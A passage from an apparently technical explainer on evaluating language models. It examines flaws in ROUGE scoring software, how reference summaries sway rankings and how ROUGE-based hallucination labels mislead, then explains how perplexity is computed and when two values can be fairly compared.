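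The software was often faulty too. Only 35% of the papers cited a ROUGE package, and 76% of those citations were to packages with scoring errors. Grusky found the errors by running 17 unofficial packages on about 13,000 summaries and comparing their scores with those from Lin's original software. Only one package always gave the same scores as Lin's, and its developers distributed it together with a faulty package of the same name. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty packages, assuming that authors who cited no package used roughly the same mix as those who did.

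The errors varied in importance. Google's package agreed with the original on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 when stemming was off. With stemming on, 14% of its ROUGE-1 scores differed, though a difference could be tiny. A Microsoft package, popular for scoring image captions, calculated a version of F1 that gives recall extra weight, apparently because its programmers had confused two of the original's settings. The extra weight added 1.33 points to Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score.

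Grusky looked for a faulty package that would give Lead-3 the highest score of any summariser, to show how far such a package could distort a result. Scored correctly, Lead-3 gets 40.34 on ROUGE-1, and the best of the five models he compared it with gets 47.78. One popular package had a bug that made it treat every character as a word. With this package Lead-3 scored 73.89, because two English texts on the same subject share far more letters than words. The same bug would raise the ROUGE-1 score of "no known penicillin allergy" from 0.18 to 0.68, because 20 of its 24 letters have a match in the reference.

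### Reporting and software since the audit

There is little sign that reporting has improved much. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtova, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of the papers that used ROUGE, 62.6% gave no implementation details. This is close to Grusky's finding that 65% cited no package, although the two reviews used different criteria. Most of the 110 papers were also written before Grusky published his audit in July 2023, so the survey can't show whether researchers responded to it. Schmidtova and colleagues recommend that researchers name the library they used and give its version and settings in an appendix.

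Some of the packages that Grusky tested have not changed since. DepScope, a directory of software packages, lists the version of Google's package that he tested, 0.1.2 from July 2022, as the current one. The package gets about 797,000 downloads a week. Many of those are probably automatic installations, but the package is clearly still in wide use. The tested version of another package, *rouge 1.0.1* (2021), is also still the latest. Its developer warns that results may differ slightly from the official script's, and in Grusky's test 98% of its ROUGE-1 scores differed.

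Users still have to choose the settings. Google Cloud's evaluation tools compute ROUGE with stemming and sentence splitting off by default, while the example command on the PyPI page for Google's package turns both on. The two setups will give different scores for the same summaries.

### A different reference, a different ranking

Even with correct software and identical settings, the ranking of models can depend on who wrote the references. Researchers in Munich and Utrecht tested this in *References Matter* (2025), using three collections that have several human summaries of each document. For each document, they picked one human summary at random as the reference. They then scored every model against these references and ranked the models. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite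 ones.

One study ranked 20 models on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings produced by different reference summaries. The average τ for ROUGE-1 was 0.51. The share of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, so about one pair in four switched order when the references changed. In the worst case τ was slightly below zero, so just over half the pairs switched. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, gave more stable rankings. Its average τ was 0.79, so about one pair in ten switched.

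The rankings vary because people summarise the same text differently. When the researchers scored each human summary in SummEval against the others, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. For a typical article, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1, while the outputs of all the models spanned less than 20. When scored against ten summaries by paid workers, the news sites' published highlights scored lower than nearly every model on the n-gram measures. Yet the half-point gaps between top models in Grusky's comparison come from scoring them against highlights from the same source.

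ROUGE becomes more stable with more references. When only the best-matching reference counted, it needed between five and ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over all the references worked better. However, most collections have only one reference per document, and *References Matter* found that 79% of recent conference papers on summarisation used ROUGE.

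Scoring more documents may also help. On a third collection, of 489 news articles with summaries of at most 75 characters, the rankings by ROUGE-1 were almost identical whichever references the researchers drew (average τ of 0.99). They suspect this is because the summaries were so short, but the number of articles could be another reason, since chance differences between references average out over a larger set. Lin's results also suggest this, because extra references did not improve the correlation with human ratings when there were 624 summaries per program. But a large test set would not remove a consistent difference in style. If one doctor wrote all the references for a hospital's test, a model that happened to share that doctor's phrasing would have an advantage on every record.

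## Does more word overlap mean a better or truer text?

The two penicillin sentences show two different failures of ROUGE-1. The false one, which copied the reference but left out "not", scored 0.92, while the true one, which reworded the same fact, scored 0.18.

To find out how often this matters in practice, researchers compare ROUGE scores with people's ratings. A system-level correlation compares each model's average score with its average rating, which matters to a developer choosing between models. A text-level correlation compares scores and ratings one summary at a time, which matters to a doctor reading one patient's summary. The system-level correlation can be high while the text-level correlation is close to zero, because chance differences between single texts largely cancel out in an average.

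### Ranking whole systems

The most widely used ratings come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Experts rated summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles by 16 models from 2017 to 2019. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether its sentences fit together), consistency (whether its facts agree with the article), fluency (whether its sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether it picks out what matters). The table shows how closely several automatic measures' rankings of the models matched the experts' rankings, in Kendall's τ, with 11 reference texts per article.

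| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A τ of 0.53 means that ROUGE-1 put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order as the experts. That is better than might be expected for factual consistency, and copying may explain it. In the last row, models that copied longer passages from the article were more consistent, since a copied sentence is rarely false. Copying probably raised the ROUGE scores too, because the reference highlights stay close to the article's wording. If so, the correlation would be weaker for models that write in their own words.

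The 16 models also differed a lot in quality, which makes ranking them easier. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested how well ROUGE ranks models with nearly the same ROUGE score. They used the SummEval relevance ratings and a second collection, REALSumm, with 25 models. Over all pairs of models, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. When they kept only the pairs less than half a ROUGE-1 point apart, τ fell to 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on REALSumm. Recent papers reported an average improvement of half a point on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so for a typical published improvement, ROUGE agreed with people about half the time, as expected by chance.

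That estimate rests on few comparisons, because only about a fifth of the SummEval pairs, roughly 24, were that close. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that the human ratings may be too noisy to separate such similar models. They found that gaps of 5 to 10 points usually did identify the better model.

Even a large gap in ROUGE scores can favour the wrong model when the models work differently. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3, prompted with a simple instruction, with two models trained on collections of news summaries. For each of 100 recent CNN and 100 recent BBC articles, three people picked the best and worst summaries. The researchers calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each of the standard CNN and BBC test sets.

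| Model | Chosen as best, CNN | ROUGE-1, CNN | Chosen as best, BBC | ROUGE-1, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 38.5 | 20% | 49.7 |
| T0 | 8% | 35.1 | 30% | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 31.9 | 57% | 28.8 |

People preferred GPT-3's summaries on both sites, although these had the lowest ROUGE scores. On the BBC articles, GPT-3 scored 21 points below BRIO, which had the highest score. People chose BRIO as the worst of the three models for 56% of those articles, often because its summaries were misleading or wrong.

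The ratings used newer articles than the scores did, because GPT-3 might have seen the older ones in training. This makes the comparison less direct, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A likelier explanation is that BRIO had learned to imitate the references and GPT-3 had not. On a fourth collection, which T0 had not trained on, T0 lost its lead and scored below GPT-3. GPT-3 was also the unanimous choice of the three raters for fewer than 30% of the articles.

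### A medical test

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, studied medical summaries, where mistakes matter more than in news and style may matter less. Six systems read the abstracts of medical studies and wrote the conclusion of a review, and the reference was the review's published conclusion. Two annotators with biomedical training checked whether each output agreed with the reference about the patients, treatment and outcome, and about the direction of the effect (whether the treatment helped, harmed or made no difference). In a separate test, five people compared outputs in pairs and chose the one that reflected the reference more accurately.

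The table ranks the six systems from 1 (best) to 6.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The system with the best ROUGE score, ITTC-2, was the worst at giving the right direction of effect. The system people liked best came fifth on ROUGE. The rank correlation between ROUGE and agreement about patients, treatment and outcome is −0.66, and between ROUGE and overall preference it is 0.03. Six systems are too few to establish that the relation is negative, but these results don't support using ROUGE here.

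The references are unlikely to explain this result, because the annotators judged agreement with the same text that ROUGE used. The annotators were looking for something other than word overlap.

### Scoring single texts

The text-level results from the same study are more reliable, because they cover 597 summaries. A high ROUGE score for one summary did not indicate whether that summary was right. ROUGE's correlation with the annotators' judgements was −0.01 for fluency, −0.01 for patients, treatment and outcome, 0.01 for the direction of the effect and −0.04 for the strength of the claim.

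*References Matter* found that, in ordinary texts too, word overlap had little or no correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, summarized 48 documents from 12 genres, and three computational linguistics students rated the summaries. The correlations were lower than for the older models in SummEval. Adding references had improved the correlations for the older models but didn't for the newer ones. One reason may be that good summaries differ from each other in ways that word counts don't capture.

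None of these ratings measures how useful a summary is at work. A study of clinical notes came closer by measuring how long doctors took to correct notes that a program had drafted from consultations. In a 2022 blog post, *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Reiter reports that his student Francesco Moramarco and colleagues compared this editing time with several automatic scores, including seven variants of ROUGE. Edit distance, a cruder measure that counts the character changes needed to turn the draft into the reference, correlated more strongly with editing time than all seven, at 0.55. Reiter considers 0.7 the minimum for a useful score, so he would not rely on edit distance either.

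More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic measures on more than 1,500 human-rated summaries of texts ranging from short news articles to patents and government reports. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or negatively with the ratings. However, the study concentrated on evaluation without reference texts, so it is weaker evidence about ROUGE as it is normally used.

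### When the reference is a poor target

Similarity to a reference is a sign of quality only if the reference is itself a good summary, which is doubtful for news collections. In one example from Fabbri and colleagues, the reference for a football story ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, and experts rated that reference 2 out of 5 for consistency. A model would raise its ROUGE score by adding the same invitation.

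Model summaries can now be better than even carefully written references. In *References Matter*, the students rated human and model summaries without knowing which were which. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 for coherence and the human ones 4.54, and the students picked a Claude summary as the best about twice as often as a human one. Once a model writes better than the reference's writer, further improvement may make its text less like the reference and lower its ROUGE score.

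A clinical reference may also contain facts that are missing from the model's input. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, examined 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database of American patient records. They split each doctor's discharge summary into single facts and looked for each fact in the earlier notes, which were the models' only input. Those notes supported only 6,301 of the doctors' 33,522 facts, or 18.8%. Many of the others were presumably true, such as decisions about medication and follow-up made on the day of discharge.

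A model that reported every supported fact, and nothing else, would therefore still miss 81% of what was in the references. It could match more of them only by guessing. In this study, ROUGE-L tracked agreement on unsupported facts more closely than agreement on supported ones for both models tested. A developer who adjusted a summariser to raise its ROUGE-L score might make it more likely to write plausible discharge plans that no doctor had made. A judge model, GPT-OSS 120B, classified facts as supported or unsupported by the notes, so the exact percentages depend on its classifications.

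The BBC test set has a similar flaw. Its references are the first sentences of the articles, and the models receive only what follows. If the first sentence contains a name or figure that doesn't appear again, a model can match the reference only by inventing that detail. This probably contributed to the errors that readers noticed in BRIO's summaries.

### Overlap as a test for false answers

Some researchers have used ROUGE as a measure of truth when developing hallucination detectors. These programs estimate whether a model's answer is false from signals such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Checking thousands by hand takes a lot of work, so they often label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3.

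*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this shortcut on three collections of factual questions, using answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two examples from the paper show the rule's errors. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that the book "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was "1813". The full reply has 12 words, one of which matches, so its F1 is 2 × 1/(12 + 1) = 0.15 and the rule labels it as hallucinated. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the rule accepts the wrong number.

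The first kind of error is easy to predict from the formula. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(w + 1) for an answer of w words. F1 is therefore below 0.3 for any such answer of six or more words, even a true one.

To check the labels against people's judgement, the researchers took 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. Three annotators marked each answer as correct or not, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the labels from the ROUGE rule and from GPT-4o-mini, a judge model that was given the reference answer.

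| Method of labelling | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 |
| Judge model | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 |

Both methods caught nearly all the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge model. (The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations, which is the reverse of what its table gives.)

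The researchers chose cases where the two methods conflicted, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. But the sample must also have included cases where the methods agreed. Otherwise, exactly one method would have caught each wrong answer, and the two recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91.

Across the whole NQ-Open collection, the ROUGE rule labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and 92.2% as hallucinated, while the judge model labelled 39.0% as correct and 61.0% as hallucinated. If the judge model was right, at least a third of the ROUGE labels for hallucination were false alarms. The difference was much smaller when the prompt included five examples of short answers. For Llama it almost disappeared, with 28.1% correct by one count and 29.2% by the other.

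Inaccurate labels can make a poor detector look good. One of the detectors flags answers with high perplexity, meaning answers whose words the model gave low probability. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the perplexity detector had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge model's labels.

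The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower figure: (0.852 − 0.584)/0.584 = 0.459. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for chance being 0.5. The detector's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

This was the largest drop among the main detectors. For Llama on the same questions, the perplexity detector's score barely changed (0.709 and 0.700), and on the trivia questions it was higher with the judge model's labels. The paper's evidence is strongest for Mistral, whose longer answers the ROUGE rule penalized most.

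Length explains much of the detectors' apparent success under ROUGE. The researchers tried a detector that only measured the length of each answer. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, it had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels, higher than any of the real detectors, but 0.634 with the judge model's labels. They also repeated the content of the answers without changing any facts, and four repetitions raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. A developer who trusted these numbers might deploy a detector that mostly warned people about long answers.

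In the paper, however, ROUGE agreed with the judge model's labels better than BERTScore, BLEU or SummaC, a program for checking consistency. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE's AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, compared with 0.769 and 0.730 for BERTScore. For short factual answers, then, overlap does contain information about correctness. A fixed cut-off of 0.3 loses some of this information because the score also depends heavily on length.

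### Scores that compare meaning

BERTScore and similar measures replace each word with a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its use in context. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings, so "allergy" can get credit for matching "allergic". But "severe" and "moderate" also occur in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings, so these measures are poorly suited to catching the error in the heart patient's summary.

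Their agreement with human ratings is mixed. On SummEval, BERTScore correlated slightly better than ROUGE-1 with experts' ratings of relevance, but its correlation with their ratings of factual consistency was only τ = 0.04. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), it had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings of how well 126 summaries covered the arguments in a debate. In the medical review study, the system with the highest BERTScore was the one that people ranked last.

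Wang and colleagues got better results with a narrower measure of overlap. They used a program to pick out the phrases that named patients, treatments and outcomes, and counted matches only among those. At the level of individual texts, this score had a correlation of 0.36 with the annotators' judgement of the same three things. Its correlation with their judgement of the direction of effect was only 0.03, since a text can name the right drug and still be wrong about whether it worked.

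Judge models can process a whole sentence and detect a missing "not". *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 was given the abstracts of the papers being summarised, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality. Some other automatic measures of factuality in the same study, including one based on a language model, correlated only weakly with people's ratings. Nguyen and colleagues also found that judge models' ratings agreed with people's much better than ROUGE scores did, especially for language quality, though that is probably not a hospital's main concern.

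Judge models also make mistakes. In the sample from *The Illusion of Progress*, about a quarter of the answers that the judge labelled as hallucinated were correct according to the annotators. A judge's results can also change when researchers reword its instructions or its developer updates it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) therefore advises researchers to keep the same judge throughout a study.

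Recent clinical studies often split the judge's task into smaller steps. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but it also uses a judge model to break each summary into up to 60 claims. The judge labels each claim as supported by the doctor's summary, contradicted by it or not addressed. With this method, "the patient is allergic to penicillin" should count as a contradiction. A reviewer can read the contradicted claims and check whether the judge was right, which isn't possible with a single score such as 0.92.

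### What ROUGE is still useful for

Researchers seldom explain why they choose an automatic measure. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* counted 634 uses of such measures in papers from 2023, and the papers gave no reason for 486. They cited the measure's use in earlier work in 65 cases and its correlation with human judgement in only five.

ROUGE is still useful. It takes very little computation, even on thousands of summaries, and it doesn't require sending patients' records to another company's model. With the same software, settings and references, it gives the same result every time. It also lacks a judge model's particular biases, such as a tendency to score confident prose or text that resembles its own higher. If ROUGE and a judge model disagree sharply about two systems, that suggests someone should read the outputs.

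ROUGE is most useful for following one system over time. Suppose the hospital's summariser usually scores about 0.40 on a fixed set of records, and after a software update it scores 0.25. Something has clearly changed, though the score doesn't show whether the summaries are worse. Perhaps a new length limit is cutting them off, or the program is reading the wrong notes. A developer can run this check every night and call in a doctor only when the score changes. But a steady 0.40 doesn't show that the facts are still right, because a few wrong words among thousands would hardly affect the score.

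### When the wording itself matters

Shared wording is sometimes what a developer needs to measure. For example, a language model may have memorised parts of its training text, and if these included patients' records or copyrighted books, reproducing them word for word would itself be a harm. The developer can test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and comparing the wording of its continuation with the original. The test doesn't depend on whether the text is true or well written, so the usual objections to ROUGE don't apply.

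The choice of n matters when ROUGE is used to detect copying. Any two clinical notes share many single words and pairs of words, so a high ROUGE-1 score is weak evidence of copying. A shared run of several dozen words is much harder to explain by chance. ROUGE-L can also mislead, because it allows gaps between matching words and can count common words scattered over a long text. Developers should look at the highest scores rather than the average, because a model that reproduces one record in full and none of the 999 others will have a low average overlap.

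Wang and colleagues looked for repeated long n-grams in the outputs of medical review systems and found that the systems relied heavily on stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's outputs. For some systems, more than 80% of outputs contained ten-word sequences that recurred across summaries, whereas the human conclusions contained almost none. Up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also occurred in the training summaries, and almost none came from the studies the systems were meant to summarise. One such phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", which states a medical finding. A system that repeats this phrase from its training summaries will sometimes match the reference and gain ROUGE points without having weighed any evidence.

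Human authors also use stock phrases, so shared wording can count as evidence of memorisation only when compared with a baseline. Here, the baseline was the conclusions that human authors had written for the same reviews. For a patient's record, a developer could check whether a similar model that had never trained on the record produced the same words.

The same measurement is less reliable for showing that a model no longer knows something. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to remove her data, and the developer trains the model further to make it forget her record, which is called unlearning. The developer then asks the model about her allergies and compares its answer with the sentence in the record, "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". If the model answers "no known penicillin allergy", the overlap is low even though the model has stated the fact. If it declines to answer, the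 overlap is also low, but the model may only have learned to refuse that question.

Low overlap shows that the model did not repeat the original words in reply to that prompt. To find out whether the information is gone, the developer would have to ask in other words and other languages, offer the fact as one of several options, and check whether the model still gives the fact an unusually high probability. It would also help to check whether a small amount of unrelated training brings the old answer back. The developer would need to compare all of these results with those of a model that had never seen the record, since that model might also guess that a patient has no allergy to penicillin.

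## How is perplexity computed, and when can two values be compared?

Unlike ROUGE, perplexity doesn't require the model to generate text. A developer runs the model on existing text, such as a page of clinical notes, and combines the probabilities the model gave to each token in that text into one number.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a short text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, each based on the tokens before it. The model's probability for the whole text is the product:

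0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 1/256

A product like this shrinks with every extra token, so a long text is usually less probable than a short one. To correct for length, the software takes an average per token. It uses logarithms because they turn the product into a sum, which can be divided by the number of tokens. The negative base-2 logarithms of the four probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 8 bits, or 2 bits per token. This average is the log-loss, and raising 2 to that power gives a perplexity of 2² = 4.

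For a text of N tokens, the formulas are

log-loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(log-loss)

Here "exp" means raising the base of the logarithm to that power. Most software uses natural logarithms, which give a log-loss of 1.386 in this example and the same perplexity of 4.

A model that gave every token a probability of 0.25 would also have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises using the "number of choices" only as an intuition, because a model's uncertainty can be very low for one token and very high for the next.

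Perplexity also doesn't convert into accuracy. Suppose the answer on a form is "yes" 90% of the time, and a model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its best guess is right 90% of the time, but its perplexity is 1.38, and the reciprocal of that is 0.72, not 0.9.

A single token to which the model gives a very low probability can raise perplexity a lot. If the model had given the third token a probability of one in a million instead of 0.125, that token would have contributed 19.9 bits instead of 3, and the perplexity of the text would have been 75.

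### Entropy and the origin of the score

Some text can't be predicted well, such as a new patient's date of birth in a clinical note. The entropy of a kind of text is the average number of bits per token that the best possible predictor would need. The average for a given model is its cross-entropy, which can't be lower than the entropy. The model's log-loss on a sample of text is an estimate of its cross-entropy. Even an ideal model would therefore have a perplexity above 1 on clinical notes, but nobody knows exactly how far above.

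In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used this relation to study English itself. Their model, which predicted each word from the few before it, needed 1.75 bits per character on a broad sample of printed English. The entropy of English should therefore be no higher than about 1.75 bits per character.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to compare the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. They showed that vocabulary size is a poor measure of difficulty, because a task with a large vocabulary is easy if only a few words are likely at any point.

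### The same text in four tokens or two

The formula averages over tokens, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model's tokenizer, the program that divides the text, cuts the same short text into two tokens instead of four, and the model gives each a probability of 1/16. The probability of the whole text is again 1/256, or 8 bits. That is now 4 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. The second model's perplexity is four times the first's, even though both predict the text equally well.

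Similarly, Meta's Llama 3 8B has a higher perplexity than its predecessor, Llama 2 7B, but fewer bits per character. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a guide to measuring perplexity with a program for running open models, gives 6.23 for Llama 3 and 5.80 for Llama 2 on the same Wikipedia articles. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. Dividing each model's bits per token by these lengths gives about 0.67 bits per character for Llama 3 and 0.80 for Llama 2.

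This conversion is rough because Meta didn't measure token lengths on the Wikipedia articles. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that, for most tokenizers, the average number of characters per token differed almost tenfold between emojis at one end and essays or code at the other.

Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, avoided this problem by counting the tokens in the test text itself. They took each model's total log-loss and divided it by the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces from the same text, 288,768. This changed the order of several of their 18 models, including these two:

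| Model | Its own token count | Perplexity per own token | Perplexity per Llama 3 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |

Mixtral's lead came from its tokenizer, which cuts text into smaller pieces that are easier to predict one at a time.

### Bits per byte

The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. Bits per byte is the total number of bits divided by the number of bytes:

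bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

If the short text above is 16 bytes long, the four-token model scores 4/16 × 2 = 0.5 and the two-token model scores 2/16 × 4 = 0.5. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models with different tokenizers on 18,523 documents. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an evaluation program, describes how to assign each token's loss to the bytes it covers, so developers can see which kinds of text one model predicts worse than another.

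Bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the vocabulary is just the 256 bytes, such a model needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. If it has 24,000 tokens that average four bytes each, the model needs 14.6 bits per token, or about 3.6 bits per byte. The second model scores much better because its vocabulary includes common strings of letters as single tokens, which makes ordinary English more probable before any training.

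Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score can't give all untrained models the same value if it also gives equal values to models that make the same predictions, and its best value only to the true probabilities. Losing either of those two properties would be a worse defect than scoring untrained models differently. Bits per byte is therefore a fair way to compare how well models, together with their tokenizers, predict a text, but it is less suitable for comparing how much each model learned in training.

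Comparisons between languages are even harder. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model tested on a script that was not in its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes, and the larger number of tokens makes the perplexity artificially low. In Greek, for example, each letter takes two bytes, and the first is nearly always one of the same two values, so a model could learn to predict half the bytes without knowing any Greek. Bits per byte doesn't solve this, because a Greek text has about twice as many bytes as an English one with the same number of letters.

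### What else has to match

Two perplexity values can be compared only if the test text is the same, down to its formatting. In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it. The larger figure is several times the size of the model's vocabulary, so the model did worse than if it had given every token the same probability. The researchers warn that such differences can come from how people processed the files rather than from the original writing. A hospital that removed headings and abbreviations from its notes before testing one model would have to do the same before testing another.

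Perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the model can use. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The simplest way to test it on a longer document is to split the document into separate chunks of that length, but then the model has no earlier text at the start of each chunk. The alternative is to let the chunks overlap and count each token only once. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compares the two methods on the second-largest version of GPT-2, using the same tokenizer and text. With separate chunks, the perplexity was 19.44. It was 16.44 when each chunk started 512 tokens after the previous one, so that nearly every token had at least 512 others before it.

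The evaluation software described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) uses chunks that don't overlap, because overlapping chunks take more computing. This gives an advantage to models that can read longer chunks, since they make fewer predictions with little or no earlier text. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital with long records may want to credit a model for using earlier pages, while a researcher comparing two sets of training data would give both models the same limit on chunk length.

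As with any benchmark, the test text also has to be new to the models, because a low perplexity on memorised text doesn't show how well a model predicts new text. Before training six models, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training data for paragraphs from the test texts and deleted every document that contained one. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents, depending on the collection. They didn't do this for computer code, where short lines recur so often that a match means little.

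People who test finished models usually can't check the training data. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on program code. They tried to avoid code the models had trained on by using only code under licences that some developers say they exclude from training. Of the 18 models they tested, only the three versions of StarCoder 2 had a documented filter of this kind, so they could not confirm whether the other 15 had trained on such code.

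Even when all of this matches, differences in software can change the result, and the llama.cpp guide warns against comparing its values with those from other programs. It recommends perplexity mainly for comparing versions of one model, such as before and after quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 6.23 at 16 bits per weight, 6.41 at roughly 4 bits and 9.75 at roughly 2 or 3 bits. Everything else is the same, so the increase must come from the quantization. The first two values are each uncertain by about 0.04, but the difference between them is uncertain by only 0.005, because both versions are tested on the same text and its hard passages raise both values.

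A hospital may not be able to make any of these comparisons. Many companies that sell access to a model return only its text, without the probabilities, as *Lessons from the Trenches* pointed out in 2024. The hospital could measure perplexity on its own notes if it ran an open model, but often could not if it used a commercial one.

### Why a chat model can score worse

Developers usually build a chat model by first training a base model to predict a huge collection of text, then training it further to give replies that people find helpful. According to the llama.cpp guide, this further training typically raises perplexity even though people rate the outputs more highly.

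Suppose the test text is a web page of quiz questions with the answers at the bottom, so "What is the capital of France?" is followed by another question. A base model trained on many such pages might give the next question's first word a probability of 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. A chat model has been trained to answer questions, so it puts nearly all its probability on a reply and might give that word only 1/1,000, a loss of about 10 bits. The training that makes the chat model more useful to users also makes it worse at predicting this page.

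Further training that teaches a model to write in one polite, orderly style can also lower the probability it gives to other styles. Its perplexity on a hurried doctor's abbreviated notes would then rise, although it might still summarise them well. But a rise could also mean that the training damaged the model's knowledge of medicine. A developer would have to test the model on medical tasks to find out which had happened.

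### Perplexity of human text and perplexity of generated text

Researchers evaluate a model by its perplexity on text written by people. They also use perplexity to measure the fluency of text that a model has generated, by running a different model over it. The idea is that a model trained on a great deal of human writing will give garbled sentences a low probability.

Both results may appear in a report simply as "perplexity". A company's claim that its summariser has a perplexity of 12 could mean that the summariser predicts doctors' notes fairly well, or that another model predicts the summariser's output fairly well. A buyer would need to know where the text came from and which model supplied the probabilities.

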